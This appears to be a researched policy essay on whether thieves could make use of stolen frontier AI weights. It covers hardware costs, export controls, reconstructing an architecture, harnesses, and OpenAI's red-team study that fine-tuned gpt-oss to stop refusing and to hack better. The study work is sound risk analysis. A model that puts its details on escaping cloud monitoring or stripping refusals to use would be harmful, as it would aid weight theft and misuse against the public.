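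None of these writers claims that a well-resourced state would gain nothing. Ord said in the interview that an actor with a lot of computing power might turn even fairly small weights into "something amazing", although he wasn't sure. Lambert accepts that models like Mythos will give the best attackers more powerful tools, and he says that the people with enough hardware, though fewer, are still many. Banerjee considers states the most frightening thieves. He thinks stealing an unreleased model that greatly sped up AI research would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

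## How much computing it takes to run a stolen model

Ord and Lambert think the cost of computing would limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. Whether it does depends on the model's size, how much output the thief wants and which chips the thief can get. Two formulas give a rough answer, and outsiders can now check them against real machines because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a very large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

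### Memory and work

A chip calculates quickly only with weights that sit in its own fast memory. The memory a model fills is

M = N × b

where N is the number of weights (engineers call them parameters when they count them) and b is the number of bytes for each. Common choices for b are 2, 1 and ½. Using fewer bytes means rounding each weight more coarsely. A trillion weights therefore fill between half a terabyte and two terabytes. If one chip lacks the room, the operator splits the weights over several chips, which then have to exchange results for every token.

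The work of producing one token is about

W ≈ 2 × A

operations, where A is the number of weights the model uses for that token. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

The simplest models use all their weights for every token, so A equals N. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts, in which A is much smaller than N. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of its K3 model, gives a total of 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Each layer but one contains 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. Including the parts of the model that every token passes through, this comes to 104 billion weights per token, less than 4% of the total.

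K3 therefore needs as much computation as a 104-billion-weight model but as much memory as a 2.8-trillion-weight one. The idle experts have to stay in memory because the next token may use any of them. Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* makes the same point, and adds that no earlier model had used so small a share of its weights at a time. This design suits a company with many customers, whose requests keep most of the experts in use. A thief running one job needs just as much memory but leaves most of it idle.

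Long texts take extra memory. To produce each new token, a model uses everything in its context (the text so far), and it stores some numbers about each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the cache, grows with the length of the text. SGLang, a project that writes free inference software, puts K3's cache at about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip, so a million-token context takes about 27 gigabytes of memory on every chip. Moonshot kept the figure that low by using a growing cache in only 24 of the model's 93 layers. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. If all 93 used a growing cache, a million tokens would take about 105 gigabytes per chip, which is more memory than an Nvidia H100 has.

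Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, each of those 24 layers now attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it probably saves less memory, since the earlier tokens have to remain available in case a later step selects them.

### Lambert's guess, worked through

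Lambert guessed that Claude Mythos has 8 trillion weights and runs on about 100 H100 chips for $10,000 a day. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 100 chips. The daily price is about $4 per chip-hour, or $3.7 million a year for all 100 chips.

At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up 4 terabytes. It would fit on fifty chips, which would cost $5,000 a day, or $1.8 million a year.

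Neither calculation includes memory for the cache or intermediate results, so a working system would need more chips. One hosting company ran Kimi K3, at roughly half a byte per weight, on 32 H100s, and the weights took up 57% of the memory. With the same compression and the same share of memory for weights, an 8-trillion-weight model would need about 91 chips. Lambert's figure of 100 is therefore reasonable for a compressed model but too low for one stored at a full byte per weight.

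The estimate of 8 trillion weights is the weak part of the calculation. In Interconnects, Lambert based it partly on prices. Anthropic was charging five times as much for Mythos as for its Opus model, and he attributed part of that difference to size. But the higher price could also reflect longer reasoning, chips that stand idle more often, or customers' willingness to pay. Anthropic has not published the size of either model. If Mythos has half as many weights as Lambert guessed, it needs half as many chips.

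### A model of known size

K3's published size is 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot designed it to run at about half a byte per weight, so M should be about 1.4 terabytes. The real file is slightly larger because some parts of the model use more bytes per weight. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, measured it at 1.56 terabytes.

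The number of chips needed to run Kimi K3 depends on the type of chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from a project that writes free inference software, says that the model barely fits on eight B300s, which were among Nvidia's newest chips, and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. NVIDIA (2026) tested it on eight GB300s. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of recommended settings, lists two machines of H200s, which normally means 16 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more. That recommendation is probably meant for companies that serve many customers, since 16 chips are enough to run the model.

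Hyperstack used H100s, which were not on vLLM's list of suitable chips, and needed 32 of them. Sixteen would have been too few to hold the weights. The software also has to divide certain parts of K3 evenly among the chips, which rules out any number between 16 and 32 and any number above 32.

The speeds differ far more than the chip counts. The table includes a test by Lambda, another company that rents out chips.

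| Chips | Tested by | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | 5.8 tokens a second for one request; 14 in total for four at once |
| 16 B200s | Lambda | 298 tokens a second in total for 32 requests at once |
| 16 GB300s | vLLM | 118 tokens a second for one request; 370 with a helper model |

K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, and an H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion a second, so 32 of them could in theory produce more than 150,000 tokens a second, but Hyperstack got only 5.8 tokens a second. The chips spent nearly all their time on other things, such as fetching weights from memory and waiting for results from chips in other machines, which were connected by ordinary network cables. Handling many requests together helps because a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for several requests. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to what a small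 operator would pay, since memory and the connections between chips matter more.

Hyperstack's server had cache room for only about 140,000 tokens, according to its log, although Hyperstack also says it kept the full million-token context and the server advertised that limit. By SGLang's figure, a million tokens would have needed 27 gigabytes per chip, and each chip had about 10 left. A thief with the bare minimum of hardware would similarly have to work with shorter contexts, which would hinder long jobs such as searching a large program for flaws.

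Even so, the run counts against part of Lambert's argument. In April he wrote that running leading AI systems was "not something you can just do on a laptop or self-service cloud portals". By the end of July, Hyperstack had run a model about a third of the size he guessed for Mythos on a self-service cloud portal. Getting it working took about 52 minutes and cost $55. Each further hour cost $64, or $2 per chip. That was the price for spare capacity, which Hyperstack can take back whenever it needs the machines. Hyperstack was advertising its own service, but it published its logs and its slow speeds, which makes the account easier to believe.

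Buying the hardware costs much more. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that 12 to 16 H200s cost 100 to 200 million yen, or about $0.7 million to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, prices Moonshot's 64 chips at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Those chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply can deliver.

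### Set against the cost of training

At Hyperstack's price, one copy of K3 costs about $560,000 a year to run. The reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would be enough to rent Hyperstack's cluster for about 139 years, or to pay for Lambert's version of Mythos for 21 years.

That training figure is old, and the leading developers have almost certainly spent more on their latest models, which would widen the gap. The lowest well-known claim is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which, according to 80,000 Hours, said it had trained the model that shook stock markets in January 2025 for $6 million. That would still pay for running one copy of Mythos for 600 days at Lambert's price.

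Counting chips gives a similar picture, since GPT-4's training took thousands of GPU-years and 32 chips provide only 32 in a year. A gang or a small country with a few hundred chips could run several copies of a frontier model but would have no prospect of training one. This counts against Ord's remark that anyone with enough computing to get much out of stolen weights could have trained a model instead.

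### Falling prices and rising ones

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year, the same rate Epoch AI found. They compared the cost of using different models to reach given scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

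A thief benefits from only part of that. Dividing five to ten by three leaves a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3 a year for hardware and competition together. Competition lowers sellers' profit margins, which a thief running a private copy doesn't pay, so only the hardware part lowers the thief's costs. If hardware accounted for the whole factor, Lambert's $10,000 a day would fall to between about $3,000 and $6,000 after a year.

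Some better algorithms also make an old model run faster. In vLLM's test, a helper model drafted several tokens ahead and K3 checked the whole draft in one pass, which roughly tripled the speed on the same chips. But the company Inferact had trained that helper specifically for K3 and given it away. Someone with a stolen model would have to train their own helper in private.

Meanwhile, the newest models have become more expensive to use. RAND's 2024 price was half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, while Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. That is about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability, according to 快刀青衣. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the benchmark progress has come from models that cost more to run.

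Both trends can be true because one is for a fixed level of ability and the other is for the best model at the time. A thief who takes a new frontier model starts with high running costs. The ten-million-token project that cost $50 at RAND's price would cost $150 through Moonshot's own service. Running it on Hyperstack's 32 chips, with four requests at once, would take more than eight days and cost about $12,700.

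### A few copies for one operation

A thief might need a single copy of the model for a few weeks to carry out one operation, such as running a hacking campaign or planning an attack. Speeding up a country's research or supplying its businesses might take thousands of copies. The table compares the rental cost, using Hyperstack's price for K3 and Lambert's price for his guess at Mythos.

| | A model like Kimi K3 (32 H100s per copy) | Lambert's guess at Mythos (100 H100s per copy) |
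|---|---|---|
| One copy for 30 days | $46,000 | $300,000 |
| One copy for a year | $560,000 | $3.7 million |
| 1,000 copies for a year | $560 million | $3.7 billion |
| Chips for 1,000 copies | 32,000 | 100,000 |

A lone person could not run either model at home. Raymond notes that volunteers posted further-compressed versions of K3 soon after its release, but even these need far more graphics memory than an ordinary computer has. Many people could afford to rent Hyperstack's cluster for a day, however, at about $1,500, and better chips would give much more for the money. At Lambda's measured speed, 16 B200s would produce ten million tokens in a little over nine hours, which would cost about $900 if each chip rented for as much as $6 an hour. The cost of renting would therefore do very little to stop an individual with one project from using a model the size of K3. It would be a bigger obstacle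 with a model of the size Lambert guessed, since $10,000 a day would soon exhaust most people's savings.

A criminal group could afford either. RAND's upper budget for an OC3 operation, $1 million, would rent Hyperstack's cluster for about 650 days. Hacking uses a lot of tokens. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute allowed each model 100 million tokens for one simulated attack on a company's network, which cost roughly $85 for the two Opus models it compared. Lambda's 16 chips handled about 1,500 tokens a second, counting both text read and text written, so they would get through 100 million in under 19 hours.

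A small state could buy the machines outright. Even the 64 chips Moonshot recommends, at about $2.4 million, would be a minor purchase for an intelligence service, though a state under American chip controls would have to get them through intermediaries or use chips that someone else owns.

Computing cost is therefore a weak obstacle to a single operation for anyone above amateur level, and even some amateurs would not find it a strong one. It would become a strong obstacle if useful answers took vastly more reasoning than today's models typically use, as in Ord's example of the puzzle that took an encyclopaedia's worth of text to solve.

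### Thousands of workers, or a whole economy

A copy is a set of chips holding one set of weights, and it can serve many users at once. Lambda's single copy of K3 handled 32 requests at a time, each at about nine tokens a second. At that rate, a laboratory that wanted 1,000 AI workers would need about 31 copies, running on 500 B200 chips. A small but rich country could probably buy that many chips.

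There are two reasons to think 500 chips is too few. Lambda's requests involved only about 10,000 tokens each, while an AI worker on a long research task may have to keep hundreds of thousands in its context, which takes more cache memory and leaves room for fewer workers. The workers would also propose experiments, which in AI research need chips of their own, so a country with only 500 would soon have to choose between running more workers and testing their ideas.

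Supplying an economy is much harder. By the work formula, a national service running K3 would need about 2,400 H100s to produce a trillion tokens a day if every chip did nothing but useful arithmetic. At the rate Lambda measured, it would need about 620,000 B200s. A well-run service would fall somewhere between those extremes, and the gap shows how much engineering matters at this scale. At Moonshot's price, the output would cost $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. No criminal group could pay that, and few small states would want to. A thief planning to use stolen weights on this scale would have to be a large state, most obviously China.

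### China's supply of chips

China can run a model of this size. Moonshot already sells access to K3, which is a Chinese model. But China lacks the computing to run as many copies as the United States could.

80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It has only roughly 16 times as much, because China gets so many chips from abroad. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power is expected to come from American chips. If both countries gave the same share of their chips to the same model, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies. It would also have to take those chips from Chinese developers, who are using them to train and serve their own models.

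Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the limits in the export rules. Smugglers bring in others, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. At the price per chip implied by 快刀青衣's estimate, that would be about 4,300 chips, enough for more than 130 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's arrangement or 43 copies of Lambert's Mythos. One smuggling network could in principle supply a sizeable covert operation, but not nearly enough chips to run the models across an economy.

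Renting is the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the finished model. A thief with stolen weights would need to carry even less, since K3 fits on an ordinary drive or two. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

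On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this channel. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says it places much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing, or about 750 H100s. TPP is the measure of chip performance in American export rules. The limit applies to companies based in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

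That limit is above what a single operation needs but below what large-scale use needs. Seven hundred and fifty H100s would hold 23 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's arrangement, or seven copies of Lambert's Mythos, so the rule does almost nothing to stop a thief who wants to run one operation. A thousand AI workers on 500 B200s would exceed the limit, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The 300 servers in Malaysia would also exceed it if each held the usual eight chips of H100 class or better.

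How well the rule works will depend on enforcement. Malaysia's experience gives some reason for optimism. After it began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But the rule can't quickly remove chips already in China, and it gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. For now China has enough computing to use a stolen model seriously in research, intelligence and hacking, but not enough to use one as widely as an American developer could.

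### Would a cloud company notice?

A thief who rents chips has to deal with a company that could refuse the business, keep records or call the police. The company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer is renting and how much data moves in and out. It generally does not look at what its customers run, and many chose it partly for that reason.

Open-weight models make stolen models harder to spot. Before K3, a customer who loaded more than a terabyte of weights onto dozens of chips might have stood out. Hyperstack now publishes instructions for doing this, and a stolen model of similar size would look much the same from outside the machines. Hyperstack would probably have to inspect the customer's files or outputs to tell the difference, and would need to know how to recognize the stolen model. The developer might be able to help if it had discovered the theft, but it might be reluctant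 to share details of its most valuable model.

The November rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says that overseas centres serving companies in the restricted countries must also identify their end users. These checks might expose a Chinese company using a Singaporean name. They would do little to stop a criminal with a plausible company in an unrestricted country, or an employee misusing a legitimate customer's access.

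Large users attract more attention, though not always quickly. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the US government, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

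A shortage of computing may do more than monitoring to stop someone from secretly running a stolen model on a large scale. Amazon, one of the world's biggest cloud providers, says it won't have enough computing to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. A stranger asking for 30,000 chips would have to compete with established customers and face many questions, while someone asking for 16 or 32 might face hardly any. A cloud company that took a day to become suspicious could still interrupt a hacking campaign that needed weeks, but not a ten-million-token job on Lambda's hardware, which would have finished within ten hours.

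## Whether thieves could get the model's full performance

A thief with enough chips still needs software that performs the same calculation the developer used in training, and a harness that lets the model work through long tasks. A mistake in either could leave the thief with a model that runs but does much worse than the developer's own service.

### Working out the architecture

Getting the model's full performance is hardest for a thief who has only the weights. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether thieves who stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model would end up with an inferior version if there were no public information about it.

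A weights file stores its numbers in blocks called tensors, each with a fixed shape, such as 8,000 rows by 8,000 columns. One commenter replied that a thief would see the size of every tensor and probably a useful name for it, and that some files also record details of the architecture. Even without names, the sizes and order of the tensors would reveal a lot about the architecture. In Kimi K3's file, for example, a reader would find 896 matching sets of tensors in almost every layer and would soon suspect that the model was a mixture of experts.

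Tensor sizes don't reveal every part of an architecture. They don't show that K3's router picks 16 experts for each token, because that number is a software setting. They also don't show the activation function, a simple formula that a model applies to its intermediate results. The commenter thought that a thief could test the standard functions one by one, but that a frontier model has too many tensors for anyone to find its whole architecture by trial and error. Anthropic's Claude had told the commenter that a wrong function would obviously break the model, but the commenter suspected that the model might work anyway. If so, a thief could settle on a slightly wrong architecture without noticing and end up with the inferior version that the questioner had in mind.

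Another commenter guessed that a thief working from a list of named tensors would need between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained, and would spend most of that time reinventing the developer's algorithms. That range is too wide to be much use, and the upper end can't be right. A million person-years is 1,000 engineers working for 1,000 years, and the developer invented the architecture with a tiny fraction of that effort. The thief also has a finished model to test guesses against.

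The lower end is more believable. The commenter mentioned Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a fair amount of work to get running properly even though people started with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation.

Only the company that built a closed model knows how many new ideas it contains. Open models mostly recombine published ideas. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka describes Arcee's Trinity, an open model from early 2026 that shares its mix of short-range and long-range attention with one earlier model, its treatment of word positions with a second, and a gating technique with a third. An engineer who knew those models would recognise most of Trinity's parts. If closed models are similar, even a thief with no code would need only months to write it, but if they depend on several unpublished inventions, it could take years.

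Two of the commenters also thought the scenario unrealistic, because anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal some of the code. RAND and Nevo likewise treat the architecture as a minor obstacle. That obstacle would matter most after a partial theft, such as one by an employee who copied the weights but had no access to the code.

### How long outsiders take with a new model

Once thieves know the architecture, they need inference software that can run it. Outside programmers face the same task whenever a company releases an open-weight model with a new design, so their experience gives some idea of how long it takes.

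Kimi K3 is the most encouraging case for a thief. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, and two free inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, could run it the same day. K3 was difficult to support because it breaks most of the assumptions that inference software relies on, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). For example, the software normally saves work by reusing its cache when two requests begin with the same text, but this is harder with K3 because most of its layers overwrite their fixed-size summary of the text so far at every token. vLLM's developers had to redesign part of its core so that it could copy the summary at useful points before the model overwrote it.

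But the programmers had a head start and help from the developer. vLLM (2026) described its preparations on 22 July, five days before the release, and said that Moonshot had contributed code for this problem. LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia. Umans, a hosting company, had no such arrangement and still offered K3 on release day, using only the public download of the model (*Kimi K3 from day zero*). But it relied on software that vLLM and SGLang had just published, so others had already done the hard part.

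Volunteers took longer with Qwen3-Next, a model Alibaba released in September 2025. They wanted to run it in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. The *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (Weekly Project News, 2025) says they expected the work to take months. Some converted the weights to llama.cpp's format but then found that the program lacked the kernels (low-level routines for a particular chip) that the model's new type of attention needed. The model ran by about the beginning of December, but Weekly Project News was still listing complaints that it was slow on some hardware. vLLM supported the model more easily because another open project had already written suitable kernels.

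Judging by these cases, a capable team that knows the architecture needs between days and about three months. A thief can't ask the developer for help, but has less to do because the software only has to run on one set of machines, whereas vLLM has to support several kinds of chip and thousands of users. A thief who also stole the developer's inference code could skip much of the work, unless the developer wrote it for chips that nobody else can buy.

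Software can also run a model badly without obvious signs of failure. Requests to K3 must follow an exact format, with special markers that separate the user's words from tool results and other material. Moonshot supplied a program to produce that format. A thief who got the format slightly wrong would probably see worse answers and might blame the model. Hosting companies can catch such errors by comparing their results with the developer's published scores, as DigitalOcean did with K3, but someone who stole an unreleased model might have no scores to compare.

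Speed takes longer to get right because it comes from many small improvements. vLLM rewrote one piece of preparatory code for K3 and cut that step from 870 microseconds to 34, which made the whole system about 6% faster. Another custom routine saved about 10% when few people were using the model at once. A thief without such improvements would have to pay for more chip time but would get equally good answers.

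### What happened after earlier leaks

Outsiders have put leaked models to use quickly. In October 2022 somebody leaked the company NovelAI's image generator, and hobbyists were running it within days. Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. A week after the leak, a programmer published the first version of llama.cpp, which ran a small Llama model on a laptop. Days later, Stanford researchers announced that they had spent less than $600 fine-tuning a small Llama model to follow instructions.

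In January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted an unexplained model on Hugging Face. Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, dates the upload to about 28 January. By 31 January people had tested it so widely that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, responded. In a statement quoted by Dataconomy (2024), he said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space. Users commenting on the upload in *Might consider attribution* asked for the full version. Even so, The Decoder reported that in most early tests the copy matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time. Those tests were informal, but they suggest that a thief with a compressed copy might lose little performance.

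All three leaked models were much easier to use than a stolen frontier model would be. NovelAI had adapted its generator from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights and code were already public. Meta had published a paper and code for Llama. Mistral had built Miqu on Llama 2, so programs that ran Llama 2 could also run Miqu. The models were also small. Miqu had 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as K3, and the largest leaked Llama had 65 billion.

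These leaks were also public, so anyone who solved a problem could share the answer. A thief who published a frontier model could expect similar help from strangers with enough chips to run it, but would get none if they kept the model secret.

### What a harness is worth

A good harness can greatly improve what a model achieves. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same games under two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

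The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only notes it had written. The Provider Adapter harness used two features of OpenAI's service. One kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, replaced older material with a shorter version when the record grew too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The table gives the scores and approximate costs at four of the six settings for how much Astra reasoned.

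| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better and cost less in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. A thief with a poor harness might therefore pay more than the developer does and get worse results.

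OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

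Outsiders could probably rebuild most of this. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers, so ARC Prize had to rely on OpenAI's service to preserve it. A thief running the weights could read the reasoning and keep it in the record. Compaction is harder to copy exactly, but a thief could have the model summarise its own work. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with both features, so the skill of using them is already in the weights. ARC Prize does not report a score for a home-made version, so this test does not show how close one would come to 99.9%.

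A competent thief would probably lose less than the full 37 percentage points. ARC Prize kept its Standard harness plain so that it could compare different companies' models fairly, but a thief would adapt the harness to the stolen model. The games also depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks. The result still gives a thief good reason to steal the harness if possible, or at least the instructions that OpenAI's engineers use to set it up.

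### Finished models and early checkpoints

A thief who steals a finished model gets the benefit of its post-training without needing to know how the developer did it. An early checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, lacks that benefit.

The cost of post-training a stolen early checkpoint depends on how good the thief wants the model to be. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that post-training techniques typically cost little and can greatly improve a model. Stanford's $600 experiment with Llama supports that for basic instruction-following. But post-training can be very expensive, as it reportedly was for xAI's Grok 4. A thief with an early checkpoint could probably make a useful assistant cheaply, but might have to spend a great deal to match the finished model on long programming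 or hacking tasks.

Software for reinforcement learning is less of an obstacle than it once was. On the day Moonshot released K3, LMSYS released support for it in Miles, a free training program. But a thief would still need thousands of suitable tasks, a reliable way to score the model's attempts, and people who know what to do when the training goes wrong.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

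Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but who knew machine learning well, had strong reinforcement learning software and could spend millions of dollars on computing. A well-funded criminal group or small state that had stolen a finished model would fit this description fairly well.

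They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. First they trained the model to stop refusing, which did little harm to its other abilities. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on biology questions and exercises. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges that required it to break into a deliberately flawed program and find hidden text.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it could search the web. But the model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model from earlier in 2025, on three of four internal tests, and beat it by only one point on the fourth. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a separate group of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

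Fine-tuning barely changed the hacking results. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. On simulated networks, which required combining many steps into one attack, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried different training methods and more elaborate ways of running the model, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

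Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on weak general ability. The model gave up on promising approaches too soon, wasted time on slow commands and misused its tools. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for that kind of work, so extra practice at hacking helped little.

Someone who steals a finished model may lose little by lacking OpenAI's fine-tuning methods, because OpenAI gained little from using them. But the thief also can't expect fine-tuning to make a model that is mediocre at hacking good at it, so it matters a great deal which model they steal. The study provides almost no evidence about early checkpoints, because Wallace and colleagues began with a nearly finished model.

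OpenAI was testing its own model before deciding whether to release it, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them, and METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent. OpenAI never published the scores that would have led it to classify the model as highly dangerous, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

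METR notes that the study did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a large state. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they might have underestimated the danger, including a small amount of training data, simple harnesses and no additional pre-training.

The hacking result is now a poor guide to what open-weight models can do. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. This simulation differed from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable.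 But newer models clearly have much more of the general ability that gpt-oss lacked, and someone who stole one would have that ability from the start.

### One model and not its successor

Even a thief who gets a stolen model's full performance has only that model, while its developer goes on to build better ones. RAND's second report covers the algorithmic insights that developers use to do this, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a new way to select training data and a cheaper way to run a finished model.

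They argue that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen insights give the ability to build frontier models. Their example of such an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. A thief who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to use, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, if they had the chips, data and engineers to train any.

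The word "immediate" is too strong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses and methods for running models efficiently as algorithmic insights, so a thief with only the weights would lack some of the know-how needed to use them well. Their evidence comes from a literature review and 20 experts, and is mostly about how to protect insights. They did not test how quickly anyone could put stolen weights to use.

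Their figures show how fast a stolen model could fall behind. They report that better algorithms make a given amount of computing about three times as effective each year, and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the effective computing behind the best models by about 15 each year. If both continued, a model stolen today would have about a fifteenth of the effective computing of the best new model after one year, and less than half a percent after two.

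Stolen weights could still help a thief train new models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, such as the architecture. A thief could also distill the stolen model, which means training a new model on its outputs, and no developer could limit how many outputs the thief collected. That could help a state train a model as good as the stolen one, or nearly so. To surpass it, the state would have to do its own research, perhaps with the stolen model's help.

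Insights are also easier to steal than weights in some ways. An employee can remember a good idea or mention it at a party, and the experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of learning secrets from people. A state that wanted to overtake a developer would therefore probably try to steal both insights and weights, while a group planning one attack has no use for the insights behind the next model.

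### Whether AI agents could do the engineering

Much of the work described above is programming. AI agents can now write a lot of code, so a thief without skilled engineers might use them to write the inference software and build the harness. The thief could buy access to an agent or run an open-weight one. The stolen model could also help once it was running, even slowly.

ARC Prize found some support for this idea when it tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. Astra built a different set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat rules and patrol movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Building a harness for a stolen model would take similar work on a larger scale. Getting inference software to run also suits an agent in one respect,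 because a badly wrong version produces gibberish and the agent can try again.

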